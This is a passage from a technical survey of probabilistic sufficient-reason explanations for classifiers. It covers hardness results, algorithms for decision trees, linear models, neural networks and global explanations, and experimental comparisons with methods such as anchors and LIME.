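| adult (forest) | 5.6 | 0.19 | 3.2 | 0.99 |
| parity5+5 (forest) | 6.8 | 0.23 | 6.4 | 0.38 |
| digits 2 and 6 (network) | 18.6 | 0.47 | 12.0 | 27.76 |
| digits 0 and 8 (network) | 28.8 | 0.51 | 10.1 | 345.24 |

The saving is smallest on the parity data, as expected, because agreement on a parity function drops to one half when a single relevant feature is left free.

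Allowing exceptions made the explanations smaller on all 24 data sets, but finding them always took longer, since estimating a count takes longer than looking for a single counterexample. Time limits ended 11 of 100 runs for the digits 0 and 8 before they found an explanation.

### Choosing the best set of a given size

Someone who knows how many features a reader can take in may prefer to fix the size at k and look for the set of k features with the highest agreement. Koriche and colleagues cite Bounia and Koriche's *Approximating probabilistic explanations via supermodular minimization* (2023) as an example of this approach.

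Solving this problem exactly would be no easier than finding a minimum δ-sufficient reason, because one could find such a reason by solving the problem for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on until the best agreement reached δ. In practice, methods that fix the size accept a set that may not be the best of that size.

Wang and colleagues do this with a beam search that ranks sets by the classifier's average score instead of by agreement. It starts with the empty set. At each step it forms every set that adds one feature to a set it has kept, and keeps the b new sets with the highest average score. It breaks ties in favor of the set that is more probable in the data. It stops at k features and returns the best set it has seen. This takes at most on the order of dkb evaluations of the average score.

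To make these evaluations fast, Wang and colleagues model the data with a probabilistic circuit, a network of sums and products that represents a probability distribution and is arranged so that one pass through it can compute many kinds of average. Their classifiers are decision forests that add up one number from each tree to get the log-odds of class 1. Since the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, they can average each tree's output separately and add the results. This gives the exact average of the log-odds, but only an approximation of the average probability, because converting log-odds to probabilities is not linear.

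On 784-pixel images of handwritten 3s and 5s, with b = 5 and k = 30, the search took 347 seconds per image with 16 processor threads, for at most 117,600 evaluations. When stopped at the number of pixels that anchors used, it took 45 seconds, while anchors took 454. With 20 pixels, the average agreement was 1.00 to two decimal places. The search chose mostly pixels in the upper part of the image, where a 3 and a 5 differ. Some of these were black where the other digit would have white pixels.

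The method does not guarantee that its set is close to the best one. Like anchors, it can miss features that help only in combination. But the earlier inequality between average score and agreement holds for any set, so it can certify the set the search finds. For example, if the average log-odds is 3 and no completion can exceed 4, the agreement is above 3/4. Wang and colleagues get an upper limit for the log-odds by adding the highest value each tree can still return. This limit is often too high because the highest values in different trees may require contradictory features, and that weakens the certificate. In their experiments, the certified agreement was high only for some of the larger explanations, although sampling showed high agreement for smaller ones too.

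### Gradient descent on a trained network

Macdonald and colleagues proposed one of the first methods of this kind for deep networks in 2019. Their method, described earlier, gives each pixel i a score sᵢ between 0 and 1 and minimises

D(s) + λ · Σ sᵢ,

where D(s) is half the expected squared change in the output. If all scores and outputs are 0 or 1, D(s) is half the probability of disagreement. The number λ is the price of including a pixel. They used 0.5 for digits and 0.05 for colour photographs, after tuning it on one image of each kind.

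The user cannot directly control the size or the agreement, and gradient descent may not find the best scores. The result also depends on how the method tracks the noise through the network. One version ignores correlations between units in the same layer, and another approximates them. In a photograph of a dog, the second version picked out finer details of the face.

### Networks that output their own explanations

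The methods described so far explain a model after training and run a new search for every input. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) instead train a network to produce its own explanations. The network has a second output that gives each feature a number between 0 and 1, and the features whose number is at least 0.5 form the explanation.

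During training, each input goes through the network twice. The second time, only the features in the explanation keep their values. Training minimises a sum of three terms:

- the usual prediction error on the first pass,
- the error on the second pass, taking the class predicted on the first pass as the right answer,
- the sum of the explanation numbers, multiplied by a weight ξ, which keeps the explanation small.

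The method has three versions, which differ in how they replace the other features. One draws random values, which corresponds to a probabilistic explanation. Another inserts a fixed value such as 0. The third looks for small changes that are most likely to alter the prediction, as an attacker would.

On handwritten digits, the version with random values selected 0.65 per cent of the pixels, or about five. Anchors used about 70, and SIS, which also looks for small sufficient sets, used about 18. Bassan and colleagues also measured how often the prediction stayed the same when the other pixels took random values. Their explanations did better than those of the three comparison methods, which scored between 91 and 94 per cent. Their method produced an explanation in about a millionth of a second, compared with 0.11 seconds for anchors and 4.34 seconds for SIS. The network's accuracy also rose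 slightly.

The results on harder tasks are mixed. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the version trained against attacks selected 0.46 per cent of the pixels, and the prediction withstood an attack on the rest for 81 per cent of the test images. Anchors selected 20 per cent of the pixels, and the prediction withstood the attack for 89 per cent of the images. Training for explanations reduced the network's accuracy on ImageNet by 4.7 per cent.

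On film reviews, the version with random words kept the prediction in 96 per cent of cases, but its explanations contained half the words. Anchors kept the prediction in 89 per cent of cases with about one word in a hundred. In a test on digits, Bassan and colleagues found that explanations stay at half the input when ξ is close to zero, because the random starting weights set them at that size. The film review explanations may be long partly for the same reason.

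These percentages are averages over test inputs, so they guarantee nothing about any single explanation, though a user can check one by sampling completions. The network may also learn to signal the class through its choice of features, which none of the three training terms penalises. For example, if it always kept pixels on the left for one class and on the right for another, the second pass could recognise the class from their position alone, at least when a fixed value replaces the omitted pixels.

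The method trains a new model, so it does not help someone who has to explain an existing one. It is also consistent with the hardness theorems, which Bassan and colleagues extend to networks with continuous inputs. Those theorems concern algorithms that must work for every network, while this training is meant to produce a network that is easy to explain.

### Sparse linear explanations

Koriche and colleagues also fix the size, but their explanation is a weighted sum of the kind described earlier. It has at most k non-zero weights and equals the model's output on the instance. Features take the values −1 and 1. The method treats the model as a black box and also works for models that output a number instead of a class. In their example, a bank charges a customer 8 per cent interest, and the explanation attributes −3 percentage points to her low debt ratio and +11 to her short credit history.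 A set of these two features would not show that one lowered the rate and the other raised it.

Their earlier bound relates two errors, each based on a quarter of the squared difference between two values. The relevance error compares the model's output on x with its output on random inputs that have the same weighted sum, so for a classifier it equals one minus the agreement. The fidelity error compares the weighted sum with the model's output over all random inputs.

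Finding the explanation with the lowest relevance error is as hard as finding the best set of features. Koriche and colleagues prove that, for any fixed agreement threshold strictly between 0 and 1, it is NP^PP-hard to decide whether a ReLU network has an explanation with at most k weights that reaches the threshold.

This does not follow directly from the theorem about sets, because an input can have the same weighted sum as the instance without having the same weighted features. For example, if the instance is (1, −1, 1) and the weights are 1, 1 and 0, the weighted sum is 0. Inputs that begin with −1, 1 also have a weighted sum of 0, although they differ from the instance in both features with nonzero weight.

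The proof reduces from E-Maj-Sat and uses the same duplicated variables as the proof for sets. The inputs with the right sum fall into groups of equal size, one for each combination of values of the weighted features. The explanation's agreement is the average of the groups' agreements, so at least one group has agreement at least that high. That group's values may differ from the instance's, but if the explanation uses only the duplicated variables, any group that reaches the threshold still gives a solution to E-Maj-Sat. As in the proof for sets, XORs make all the other features useless, this time with k + 1 new features for each old one.

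Koriche and colleagues therefore minimise the fidelity error instead. It is a quadratic function of the weights, which makes it much easier to optimise, and by the earlier bound it limits the relevance error:

relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k × fidelity error.

Each feature of a random input keeps its value in x with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ)). The bound follows from considering only the inputs with the same weighted sum as x. On these inputs the sum equals f(x), so both errors measure the same difference. The fidelity error also includes all other inputs, so it is at least the relevance error multiplied by the probability that a random input has this sum. Every input that agrees with x on the k weighted features has this sum, so the probability is at least (1 + e^(−σ))^(−k).

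| σ | Chance that a feature changes | Factor for k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 32 |
| 1 | 27% | 4.8 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 5% | 1.3 |

The bound is tight only when the random inputs barely differ from x. At σ = 3, about five features change on average in an input with 100 features, and even an explanation with no features may have high agreement. The bound also doesn't hold in reverse. An explanation can have a low relevance error despite a high fidelity error, so minimising the fidelity error can miss it.

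To find the weights, Koriche and colleagues sample inputs near x, query the model on them and fit a weighted sum in one of two ways. The first, mixed integer programming, uses a solver to find the exact best choice of k features and their weights together for the sample, which can take exponential time. The number of samples required in theory grows only with the logarithm of d and does not depend on σ, but it is still about 2.9 million for k = 5, d = 100, a sampling error of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence. Even if the fit were perfect on that sample, the theorem would guarantee an agreement of only about 0.87 at σ = 3. Koriche and colleagues report that far fewer samples are enough in practice.

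The second way, iterative hard thresholding, takes polynomial time. It repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error, then moves them to the nearest weights that have at most k non-zero values and a sum that matches the output on x. Its error may exceed the optimum by a factor that depends on k and σ, and the number of samples it needs grows roughly like e^(2σ).

Koriche and colleagues compared both versions with two widely used methods, LIME and MAPLE, which also fit a linear function to the model near x. LIME gives more weight to samples closer to x. MAPLE trains a random forest and gives more weight to samples that often land in the same leaves as x.

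MAPLE always used more than k features, and its function often did not match the model's output on x. LIME kept to k features but also failed to match the output. Because it did not have to match the output, LIME sometimes had a lower fidelity error, but both new versions consistently had a lower relevance error, which they were designed to reduce. The two versions rarely differed by more than a few hundredths. The solver proved its result optimal within seconds on small and medium data sets but not on the largest ones. Iterative hard thresholding was the fastest method.

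In the table, v is the lowest fidelity error that any explanation with k weights achieves on the sample, and ε is the permitted sampling error.

| Method | Models covered | Guarantee on probability | Guarantee on size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability solver (Arenas and colleagues) | decision trees | agreement at least δ | minimum |
| Deletion with estimates (Izza and colleagues) | any classifier with sampling, or those with a Boolean formula for ApproxMC | agreement at least δ − ε, with chosen confidence | none |
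| Beam search (Wang and colleagues) | classifiers whose average score is easy to compute, such as forests | lower limit, known only after the search | at most k features |
| Gradient descent on scores (Macdonald and colleagues) | ReLU networks | none | none |
| Self-explaining training (Bassan and colleagues) | networks trained for this purpose | none | none |
| Linear, by solver (Koriche and colleagues) | any black box | relevance error at most (1 + e^(−σ))^k · (v + ε), with chosen confidence | at most k weights |
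| Linear, by thresholding (Koriche and colleagues) | any black box | the same, with v multiplied by a factor above 1 | at most k weights |

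## Linear models: an efficient algorithm when the threshold may shift

No method in the preceding comparison guarantees both a minimum size and a short running time. For linear models, Subercaseaux and colleagues give an algorithm that guarantees both, provided it may shift the threshold δ slightly. They describe linear models as the first class with such a result.

### Why the exact minimum is hard

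An algorithm can find a minimum exact reason for a linear model by sorting the features. But if the explanation is allowed to fail on some inputs, it is hard even to decide whether the empty set is enough.

The proof uses the knapsack counting problem, which is to count the selections of items with whole-number weights that weigh at most T in total. With weights 1, 2 and 3 and T = 4, six of the eight selections fit. A linear model with the same weights and a threshold of T + 1 = 5 outputs 1 only for the two selections that are too heavy. The instance with every feature on is one of these two, so the empty set has agreement 2/8 for that instance.

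In general, the agreement of the empty set is 1 minus the share of selections that fit. The smallest size is 0 exactly when this agreement is at least δ. We could therefore count the fitting selections exactly by binary search on δ, with about d calls to an algorithm that computes the smallest size. Counting these selections is #P-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can compute the smallest size unless every problem in #P has one.

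In their proof, Subercaseaux and colleagues mistakenly assume that whenever a selection fits, the items left out are too heavy to fit together. In the example, item 2 fits, but so do items 1 and 3 together. Subtracting the share from 1, as above, corrects this.

### Letting the threshold move

The hard cases depend on knowing an agreement probability to about d binary digits, which is more precision than any user needs. Subercaseaux and colleagues therefore accept any set that is a minimum δ*-sufficient reason for some δ* between δ − ε and δ + ε. They call such a set a (δ, ε)-min-SR.

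In one of the two uses the paper describes, a bank customer wants a short explanation that holds for about 95 per cent of similar applicants. Setting δ to 0.94 and ε to 0.01 gives her a minimum set for some threshold between 0.93 and 0.95. This set is no larger than the smallest set for 0.95, and its agreement is at least 0.93.

Promising 95 per cent and delivering 93 would be misleading and could cause legal trouble, so the bank may need to be stricter. It can set δ to 0.96, so that the threshold lies between 0.95 and 0.97 and the promise holds. But the set may be much larger than the smallest one for 0.95, since a slight rise in the threshold can multiply the minimum size by nearly √d.

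### Ranking the features

The algorithm scores each feature by how far changing it would move the weighted sum towards the other class. For an instance of class 1, the score is the feature's weight if the feature is on and minus the weight if it is off. For class 0, the signs reverse. A negative score means the feature's present value favours the other class.

In an example from Subercaseaux and colleagues, the weights are (5, 1, −3, 2, −1), the threshold is 5 and the instance is (1, 0, 0, 1, 1). The weighted sum is 6, which is 1 above the threshold, so the class is 1. Each feature's score is the amount the sum falls when that feature is flipped, and the scores here are 5, −1, 3, 2 and −1. A completion keeps class 1 exactly when the scores of the changed features add up to at most 1.

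| Features fixed | Completions | Completions with class 1 | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 32 | 8 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 16 | 8 | 1/2 |
| 1, 3 | 8 | 7 | 7/8 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Features 2 and 5 come last. Changing them only raises the sum, so the agreement stays at 1 whether or not the explanation fixes them.

At δ = 0.8, the minimum reason is {1, 3}. The next best pair, {1, 4}, has agreement of only 5/8, and the worst, {2, 5}, has 1/8.

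Under the uniform distribution, fixing the k features with the highest scores gives the highest agreement of any k features. Suppose an explanation fixes feature i but leaves free a feature j with a higher score. Swapping the two never lowers the agreement, because a free feature changes with probability 1/2, and a change in i lowers the sum by less than a change in j. Repeated swaps turn any set of k features into the top k.

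Agreement also never falls as we move down the sorted list. Fixing a feature with a positive score prevents a possible loss. Once the explanation fixes all such features, no change in the remaining ones can cause a loss, so the agreement is 1.

The search for a set thus reduces to choosing how far down the list to go, and only computing the agreement remains hard. If the weights are small whole numbers, Barceló and colleagues show that a standard knapsack method counts completions quickly by recording how many produce each possible sum. With 500 features and weights between −100 and 100, there are at most 50,001 sums. Processing the features one at a time from the bottom of the sorted list gives the agreement of every prefix in about 25 million additions. For such a model, one can find the exact minimum at any δ without shifting the threshold.

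*Additive Models Explained* finds a similar pattern for additive models whose features each take only a few values. Finding a minimum exact reason takes polynomial time, and counting completions is #P-complete but feasible when the coefficients are small whole numbers.

### Searching with a random threshold

For arbitrary weights, the algorithm estimates agreement by sampling:

1. Draw δ* at random between δ − ε and δ + ε.
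2. Sort the features by score.
3. Find the shortest prefix of the list whose estimated agreement is at least δ*, using binary search.

With 500 features, the binary search tests at most nine prefixes.

The random draw is meant to avoid near-ties. Suppose that in the example δ is exactly 7/8. The set {1, 3} qualifies, but its estimated agreement would fall slightly below 7/8 in about half of samples, and the algorithm would then return three features. If δ* is instead a random number between 0.825 and 0.925, it falls within 0.001 of 7/8 only 2 per cent of the time. In the other 98 per cent of cases, an estimate with an error below 0.001 gives the right answer.

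In the general analysis, γ stands for the permitted failure probability rather than the probability gap of the earlier sections. The sampling error has to be at most εγ/log₂ d. The chance that δ* lies this close to the agreement of one given prefix is γ/log₂ d, which adds up to about γ over the log₂ d tests. Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of samples per test:

(log₂ d)² / (2ε²γ²) · ln(2 log₂ d / γ).

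For d = 500, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, this is about 3 × 10^8. Subercaseaux and colleagues say this case takes a lot of computation. Their proof gives a failure probability of up to 3γ, so guaranteeing at most 1 per cent requires replacing γ with γ/3, which raises the number to about 3 × 10^9. The total running time is of order d/(ε²γ²), up to logarithmic factors.

The proof also fails to account for how δ* affects which prefixes the search tests. In a model with 200 million equally weighted features, neighbouring prefixes can differ in agreement by less than the permitted sampling error. The search then always ends at a near-tie, and the set it returns may not be a minimum for the δ* it drew. The set is still a minimum for some nearby threshold, which is all the definition requires.

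### A fixed threshold needs far fewer samples

The same observation makes the random draw unnecessary, so the search can use δ itself as the threshold. Suppose every estimate is within ε of the true agreement and the search returns the top k features. Their estimated agreement was at least δ, so their true agreement is at least δ − ε. The estimate for the top k − 1 features was below δ, so their true agreement is below δ + ε. By the ranking argument, no other set of k − 1 features has higher true agreement.

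As long as the top k features and the top k − 1 have different agreements, there is then a threshold between δ − ε and δ + ε that the top k reach and the top k − 1 do not. The two agreements can be equal only if both are 1. The k-th feature scores at least as high as any later one, so if changing a later feature could flip the class, changing the k-th would flip it too. If fixing the k-th feature makes no difference, then no later feature matters either, and the agreement is already 1. Every sample then agrees, so the search would have stopped at a shorter prefix.

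In the example with δ = 7/8, the fixed-threshold search may return {1, 3} or {1, 3, 4}. Both are acceptable, since {1, 3} is a minimum at 7/8 and {1, 3, 4} is a minimum at any threshold slightly above it.

The sampling error now only has to be at most ε, rather than εγ/log₂ d. For d = 500, ε = 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.01, 375 samples per test are enough, compared with 300 million. The running time is of order d/ε² and depends only logarithmically on the failure probability. Subercaseaux and colleagues had left reducing the running time's dependence on 1/ε and 1/γ to future work, and this algorithm removes the dependence on 1/γ.

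The fixed-threshold version guarantees that its set is the minimum for some threshold in the permitted range, but it does not identify that threshold. Neither the customer nor the bank needs to know it.

Even the estimates can be computed without randomness. Barceló and colleagues note that a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the number of completions of a linear model as closely as desired. They show that this is not possible for neural networks under standard assumptions.

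### Why the relaxation does not help decision trees

For a decision tree, the difficulty is searching for the explanation, because the ranking of the features depends on which other features the explanation fixes. Shifting the threshold does not change that.

Kozachinskiy's theorem covers a far larger shift in the threshold than any user would accept. In its first case, a very small set of features has agreement 0.75, while in its second, even agreement 0.25 requires nearly all the features. An algorithm that finds a minimum reason for some threshold between 0.3 and 0.7 would distinguish the two cases, because whichever threshold it uses, its answer would be very small in the first and include nearly all the features in the second. By the theorem, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish them unless satisfiability can be solved in quasi-polynomial time.

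### Two thresholds

A small change to a linear model can also make a single ranking insufficient. In *Concisely Explaining the Doubt*, Fernandes and Rocha (2026) study exact reasons for linear models that decline to classify an input whose score lies between two thresholds. When the model does classify an input, sorting the features still finds a minimum reason. When it declines, the fixed features must keep the score between the thresholds. One feature may do more to keep the score above the lower threshold and another to keep it below the upper one, so no single order is right. Fernandes and Rocha instead use integer programming, which is NP-hard, but on ten public data sets it was faster than an earlier method that did not guarantee minimum size.

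Their features take values from a continuous range. With binary features, the problem is easy again, because fixing a feature either raises the lowest possible score or lowers the highest, but not both. Two sorted lists, one for each threshold, then give the minimum explanation size.

### Features that are not fair coins

The ranking argument requires every free feature to have the same chance of changing. Subercaseaux and colleagues remark that it also works if all features have the same probability of being on, but this is not quite right. Suppose the weights are 1 and −1.1, the threshold is 1, the instance is (1, 0), and each free feature is on with probability 0.1. The scores are 1 and 1.1, so the ranking puts feature 2 first. But fixing feature 2 gives agreement of only 0.1, because feature 1 must then be on, while fixing feature 1 gives 0.9. The ranking fails because feature 1 changes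 with probability 0.9 when free, and feature 2 with probability only 0.1.

If every feature has the same chance of changing, the swap argument still holds. The local distributions in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* meet this condition because each feature keeps its value in x with the same probability. For a linear model, the algorithm therefore also finds minimum explanations that are valid near x if it samples from those distributions instead of uniformly.

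In a general product distribution, the features are independent but each has its own probability of being on. Choosing between two features means weighing a likely small loss against a rare large one, and the better choice can depend on the rest of the set. Subercaseaux and colleagues left open whether an efficient algorithm exists for this case and expected it to require new techniques. The question still appears to be open. In September 2026, *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* described their theorem as the main positive result to date. Subercaseaux and colleagues also left open how to handle features with more than two values, where the size of a loss and its probability can again vary separately.

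### Subset-minimal reasons are easier

Under a product distribution, one can still find a subset-minimal reason for a linear model. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that every locally minimal δ-sufficient reason for such a model is subset-minimal, whatever the probabilities of the individual features. To confirm that a δ-sufficient reason is subset-minimal, it is therefore enough to check that no single feature can be removed. On a decision tree, a set can pass this check even when the empty set is also a δ-sufficient reason.

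The proof depends only on the signs of the scores. Suppose S is locally minimal, but some proper subset of S also qualifies. Let T be the largest such subset, and take a feature i in S but not in T.

- If the score of i is negative, removing i from S does not lower the agreement. S without i would still qualify, so S would not be locally minimal.
- If the score is zero or positive, adding i to T does not lower the agreement. The enlarged set also qualifies, so either it is a larger proper subset than T, or it equals S. In the latter case T is S without i, and S is again not locally minimal.

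Both cases contradict the assumptions.

This also gives an algorithm that finds such a set in at most d checks. It first drops every feature with a negative score, which leaves the agreement at 1. It then goes through the remaining features once, dropping each one if the set still qualifies without it. One pass is enough because, among sets without negative scores, adding a feature never lowers the agreement. Each check still requires an agreement probability, which sampling only approximates.

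A subset-minimal reason can still be much larger than the minimum. The earlier classifier, which outputs 1 if feature 1 is on or all the others are, is a linear model with weight d − 1 for feature 1, weight 1 for each other feature and a threshold of d − 1. If the algorithm drops feature 1 first when explaining the all-ones input, it has to keep all the others even at δ = 0.9, because freeing any one of them lowers the agreement to 0.75 under the uniform distribution. Trying the features in ascending order of score avoids this and finds a reason of minimum size, but that order is only known to work when all features are equally likely to change.

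## Explaining the whole classifier instead of one decision

The hardness results for decision trees and neural networks concern explanations of individual decisions. In February 2026, Bassan and colleagues showed that part of the difficulty disappears when a single set of features has to explain the whole classifier. Such a global explanation needs high agreement only on average over random inputs.

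### The average of the agreement probability

The global score of a set of features S is the probability that a random input keeps its class when the features outside S are replaced with random values. S is a global δ-sufficient reason if its score is at least δ.

Suppose the inputs are uniformly random. The features in S divide them into groups that share the same values on S. Within a group, x and z are two independent draws. If a share p of the group has class 1, both draws have class 1 with probability p² and class 0 with probability (1 − p)². The global score is therefore the average over all groups of

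p² + (1 − p)².

Fixing one more feature splits each group into two halves, with shares p₀ and p₁ whose average is p. The average score of the two halves exceeds the whole group's score by (p₁ − p₀)²/2, which is never negative, so fixing more features never lowers the global score. Bassan and colleagues prove this for every input distribution and any number of classes.

The earlier function that outputs 0 when exactly two of three features are 1 shows the difference from a single decision.

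| Features fixed | Global score | Agreement at (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17/32 | 5/8 |
| 1 | 9/16 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 5/8 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

For example, fixing one feature splits the inputs into two groups. In the group where the feature is 0, three quarters of the inputs have class 1, which gives 5/8. In the group where it is 1, half do, which gives 1/2. The average is 9/16.

Fixing feature 1 lowers the agreement for three of the eight inputs, including (1, 1, 1), and raises it for the other five. Each change is 1/8, so the average rises by 1/32.

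### Features that are worth more together

In the table, the first feature adds 1/32 to the global score, the second 1/16 and the third 3/8. A score is supermodular if a feature never adds less to a larger set than to a smaller set contained in it. Bassan and colleagues prove that the global score is supermodular when the features are independent.

For uniform inputs, the proof is short. In each group, a new feature adds half the square of p₁ − p₀. If we first fix another feature, the group splits in two, and the old difference is the average of the differences in the two parts. The average of two squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so the new feature adds at least as much as it did before the split.

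When features are not independent, one can substitute for another. Bassan and colleagues consider a classifier that returns the value of feature 1, where feature 2 matches feature 1 on 70 per cent of inputs. The empty set scores 0.52. Fixing feature 2 raises the score to 0.60, but adds nothing if feature 1 is already fixed.

### Deletion works again

The global score never falls when a feature is added, so deleting features one at a time finds a subset-minimal set, as it does in the search for exact reasons. The only remaining problem is computing the score efficiently.

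On a decision tree with independent features, each pair of leaves with the same class contributes the probability that x reaches the first leaf and z the second. This is the product of the probabilities of the tests on the two paths, with fixed features counted only once. It is zero if the paths disagree on a fixed feature. The number of ordered pairs is at most the square of the number of leaves, or 250,000 for a tree with 500 leaves, so summing over them takes polynomial time. Finding a subset-minimal δ-sufficient reason for a single decision on a tree is NP-hard even for uniform inputs, and the difference comes only from averaging over x.

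For other models, Bassan and colleagues use a data set as the distribution, with every row equally likely. They run the classifier on each row and compare the classes of rows that agree on S. This works for any model that can classify an input in polynomial time, including neural networks, and does not require the features to be independent.

However, a set of features can score well simply because it distinguishes the rows. If one column holds a customer number, that column alone scores 1, even if the classifier ignores it. Irrelevant binary features can do the same in combination. Twenty random bits have more than a million possible values, so among 1,000 rows we expect fewer than one pair to match on all 20. Nearly every row is then alone in its group, and the score is close to 1.

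A user who can tolerate a small error in the threshold does not need a data set, because with independent features it is easy to draw pairs x and z and compare their classes. If every estimated score is within ε of the true one, deletion returns a set that scores at least δ − ε, and every proper subset scores below δ + ε because the true score is monotone. With 100 features, ε = 0.01 and a failure probability of 5 per cent, about 41,500 pairs per check are enough. Bassan and colleagues list minimality under estimation error as an open problem, and this argument settles it when the threshold may shift slightly.

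### The minimum is still hard to find

At δ = 1, a global reason must include every feature that can affect the output, so there is exactly one subset-minimal global reason, and it often contains nearly all the features. Below 1, there can be a huge number of subset-minimal reasons. For a majority vote of 21 features, some values of δ make every set of 11 features subset-minimal, which gives 352,716 different explanations.

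At δ = 1, the only minimal global reason is easy to find on a decision tree. It contains a feature exactly when two leaves of different classes have paths that conflict on that feature and no other. But finding a minimum global reason on trees is NP-hard when exceptions are allowed (δ < 1) and δ is part of the input.

A reduction from the clique problem proves this. Given a graph, the reduction builds a tree that first reads a few selector features to choose a random edge, then outputs 1 if exactly one of the edge's two endpoints is on. (If the number of edges is not a power of two, the remaining leaves have a constant output.) Knowing one endpoint gives no information about the output. A set that fixes all the selectors and k vertices therefore gains only from edges that join two of those vertices, and it gains most if the vertices form a clique. Replacing a selector with another vertex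 halves the gain from every edge, so it never raises the best score when k is at least 4. The best score for this number of features therefore shows whether the graph has a clique of size k.

### A greedy guarantee and its assumptions

Since the minimum is hard to find, Bassan and colleagues approximate its size with a greedy algorithm. It starts with the empty set and keeps adding the feature that raises the score most, until the score reaches δ.

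The approximation factor depends on curvature, which measures how much a feature's contribution changes as the set grows. Each feature has a ratio of what it adds when it comes last to what it adds when it comes first. The factor is on the order of the largest such ratio plus a logarithmic term. In the three-feature example, the ratio is 3/8 divided by 1/32, or 12.

Bassan and colleagues call the factor constant for a fixed data set because its upper limit depends on the number of rows but not on the number of features. That limit can still be very large. Their proof allows a feature's first contribution to be as small as 1/N² in a data set with N rows, so the ratio could reach a million with 1,000 rows.

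It can even be infinite, as it is for a classifier that outputs 1 when exactly one of two features is on. Fixing either feature alone leaves the score at 1/2, while fixing both raises it to 1. The proof first removes every feature that adds nothing on its own as redundant, but neither feature is redundant here.

The assumption of independence restricts the result even more. If the features in a data set are independent, every combination of their values appears in some row. Ten varying binary features have 1,024 combinations, so a data set with 1,000 rows can have at most nine such features, and one with a million rows at most 19. The number of sets of varying features never exceeds the number of rows, so trying every set finds an exact minimum in polynomial time. This makes the greedy guarantee unnecessary in the setting for which Bassan and colleagues state it. Their result on subset-minimal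 sets does not assume independence, so it is not affected.

### A single decision with one data point

The earlier result by Bassan and colleagues rules out a bounded approximation for single decisions with one data point unless P = NP, but its proof has a gap. They argue that an approximation would decide whether an explanation exists, but an explanation always exists, since all d features together are sufficient.

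Padding the formula with unused features repairs the proof. Suppose a formula has ten variables and we add 990 features that it does not use. The classifier outputs 1 if the formula is true or if all 1,000 features are on. The instance has every feature on, and free features take the value 0 from the data point. If the formula is satisfiable, it is enough to fix the variables that are 1 in a satisfying assignment, of which there are at most ten. If it is unsatisfiable, the explanation needs all 1,000 features. An algorithm that approximates the smallest explanation size within any factor below 100 could therefore decide whether the formula is satisfiable. More padding rules out every factor d^(1−α), as for circuits with random completions.

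This hardness result and the easy global result for neural networks use different rules for the free features. In the hardness proof, an input can combine fixed values from the instance with free values from the data point, even if no row contains that combination. The global score compares only existing rows.

If the global score also combined rows, finding subset-minimal sets would be NP-hard even with only two data points, all ones and all zeros. The proof starts with a formula that is false when all its variables are 1 and adds a feature w. The classifier outputs 1 if w is 1 and the formula is true, or if every feature is 1. At δ = 1, a set smaller than the full one qualifies only if it contains w and the formula is true when the set's other features are 1 and the remaining features are 0. An algorithm that finds a subset-minimal set would therefore return all the features exactly when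 the formula is unsatisfiable. So for neural networks, the gap between global and single explanations depends on how one treats the data as well as on averaging. Trees with independent features are a fairer comparison, because the two ways of treating the data are equivalent there.

### Finding interactions with Fourier coefficients

In November 2026, Koriche and Bounia objected that a fixed data set covers only a negligible part of a large input space. Forty binary features have about 10^12 combinations, so a million rows cover fewer than one in a million of them. An explanation fitted to those rows may not capture how the classifier behaves on other inputs, especially when several features interact.

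They instead assume independent features and give every possible value a positive probability. They also look for the set of size k with the highest score. Their algorithm treats the classifier as a black box.

It relies on the Fourier expansion of the classifier. Let the classes be −1 and 1, and suppose again that the inputs are uniform. Each set T of features has a parity function, which is 1 if an even number of the features in T are on and −1 otherwise. The Fourier coefficient of T is the average of the classifier's output multiplied by this parity. It measures how strongly the output depends on the features in T jointly. The squares of all the coefficients add up to 1, and Koriche and Bounia show that

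global score of S = (1 + sum of squared coefficients of all T contained in S) / 2.

In the three-feature example, the last feature adds so much because the full set has a squared coefficient of 9/16, while the empty set, each single feature and each pair have 1/16. The formula also gives another proof of supermodularity, since a new feature adds the squared coefficients of all sets that combine it with features already in S, and a larger S has more such sets.

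The algorithm has three steps.

1. Find the large coefficients. There are 2^d of them, so the algorithm does not estimate each one. It divides them by whether their sets contain feature 1, then feature 2, and so on. It estimates the total of the squares in each group and discards groups with a small total. Since all the squares add up to 1, only a limited number of groups can survive each stage.
2. Discard features that matter little. For each feature, the algorithm adds up the squared coefficients of all sets of at most k features that contain it. It keeps the feature only if this sum is at least 2ε/(7k), where ε is the permitted loss in score. At most about 8k²/ε features remain.
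3. Try every set of at most k remaining features. The algorithm adds up the estimated squared coefficients for each set and returns the best one.

The first step extends Eyal Kushilevitz and Yishay Mansour's 1993 method. To estimate a group's total, it queries the classifier on pairs of inputs that have the same values for every feature the search has not yet reached. When features have more than two values, or their values are not equally likely, Koriche and Bounia replace the parities with other functions that have the same useful properties.

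With a confidence level the user chooses, the algorithm returns a set that scores within ε of the best set of at most k features. Its running time is polynomial in d and (ck/ε)^k, where c is the largest number of values a feature can take. The problem is therefore fixed-parameter tractable in k, c and 1/ε. Running the algorithm for k = 1, 2, 3, … gives a set no larger than the minimum for δ, if the user accepts a score slightly below δ − ε.

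### Tests against greedy selection

In *On the Computational Tractability of Probabilistic Global and Local Sufficient Explanation*, Yang (2026) notes that earlier work on global explanations was purely theoretical and outlines a plan for practical methods on decision trees and circuits. Koriche and Bounia tested their algorithm against a greedy method that adds the best single feature at each step.

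Some tests used classifiers designed to defeat greedy selection. When the output was the parity of a hidden set of features, the Fourier method found the best explanation in all 130 runs. The greedy method did so in 7 of the 120 runs where the hidden set had at least two features. In another test, the classifier output 1 if one particular feature was on and otherwise returned the parity of a hidden set. The greedy method chose the one feature that helped on its own and then usually stopped, with a score of 0.75. The Fourier method found all the relevant features and scored 1 in every run.

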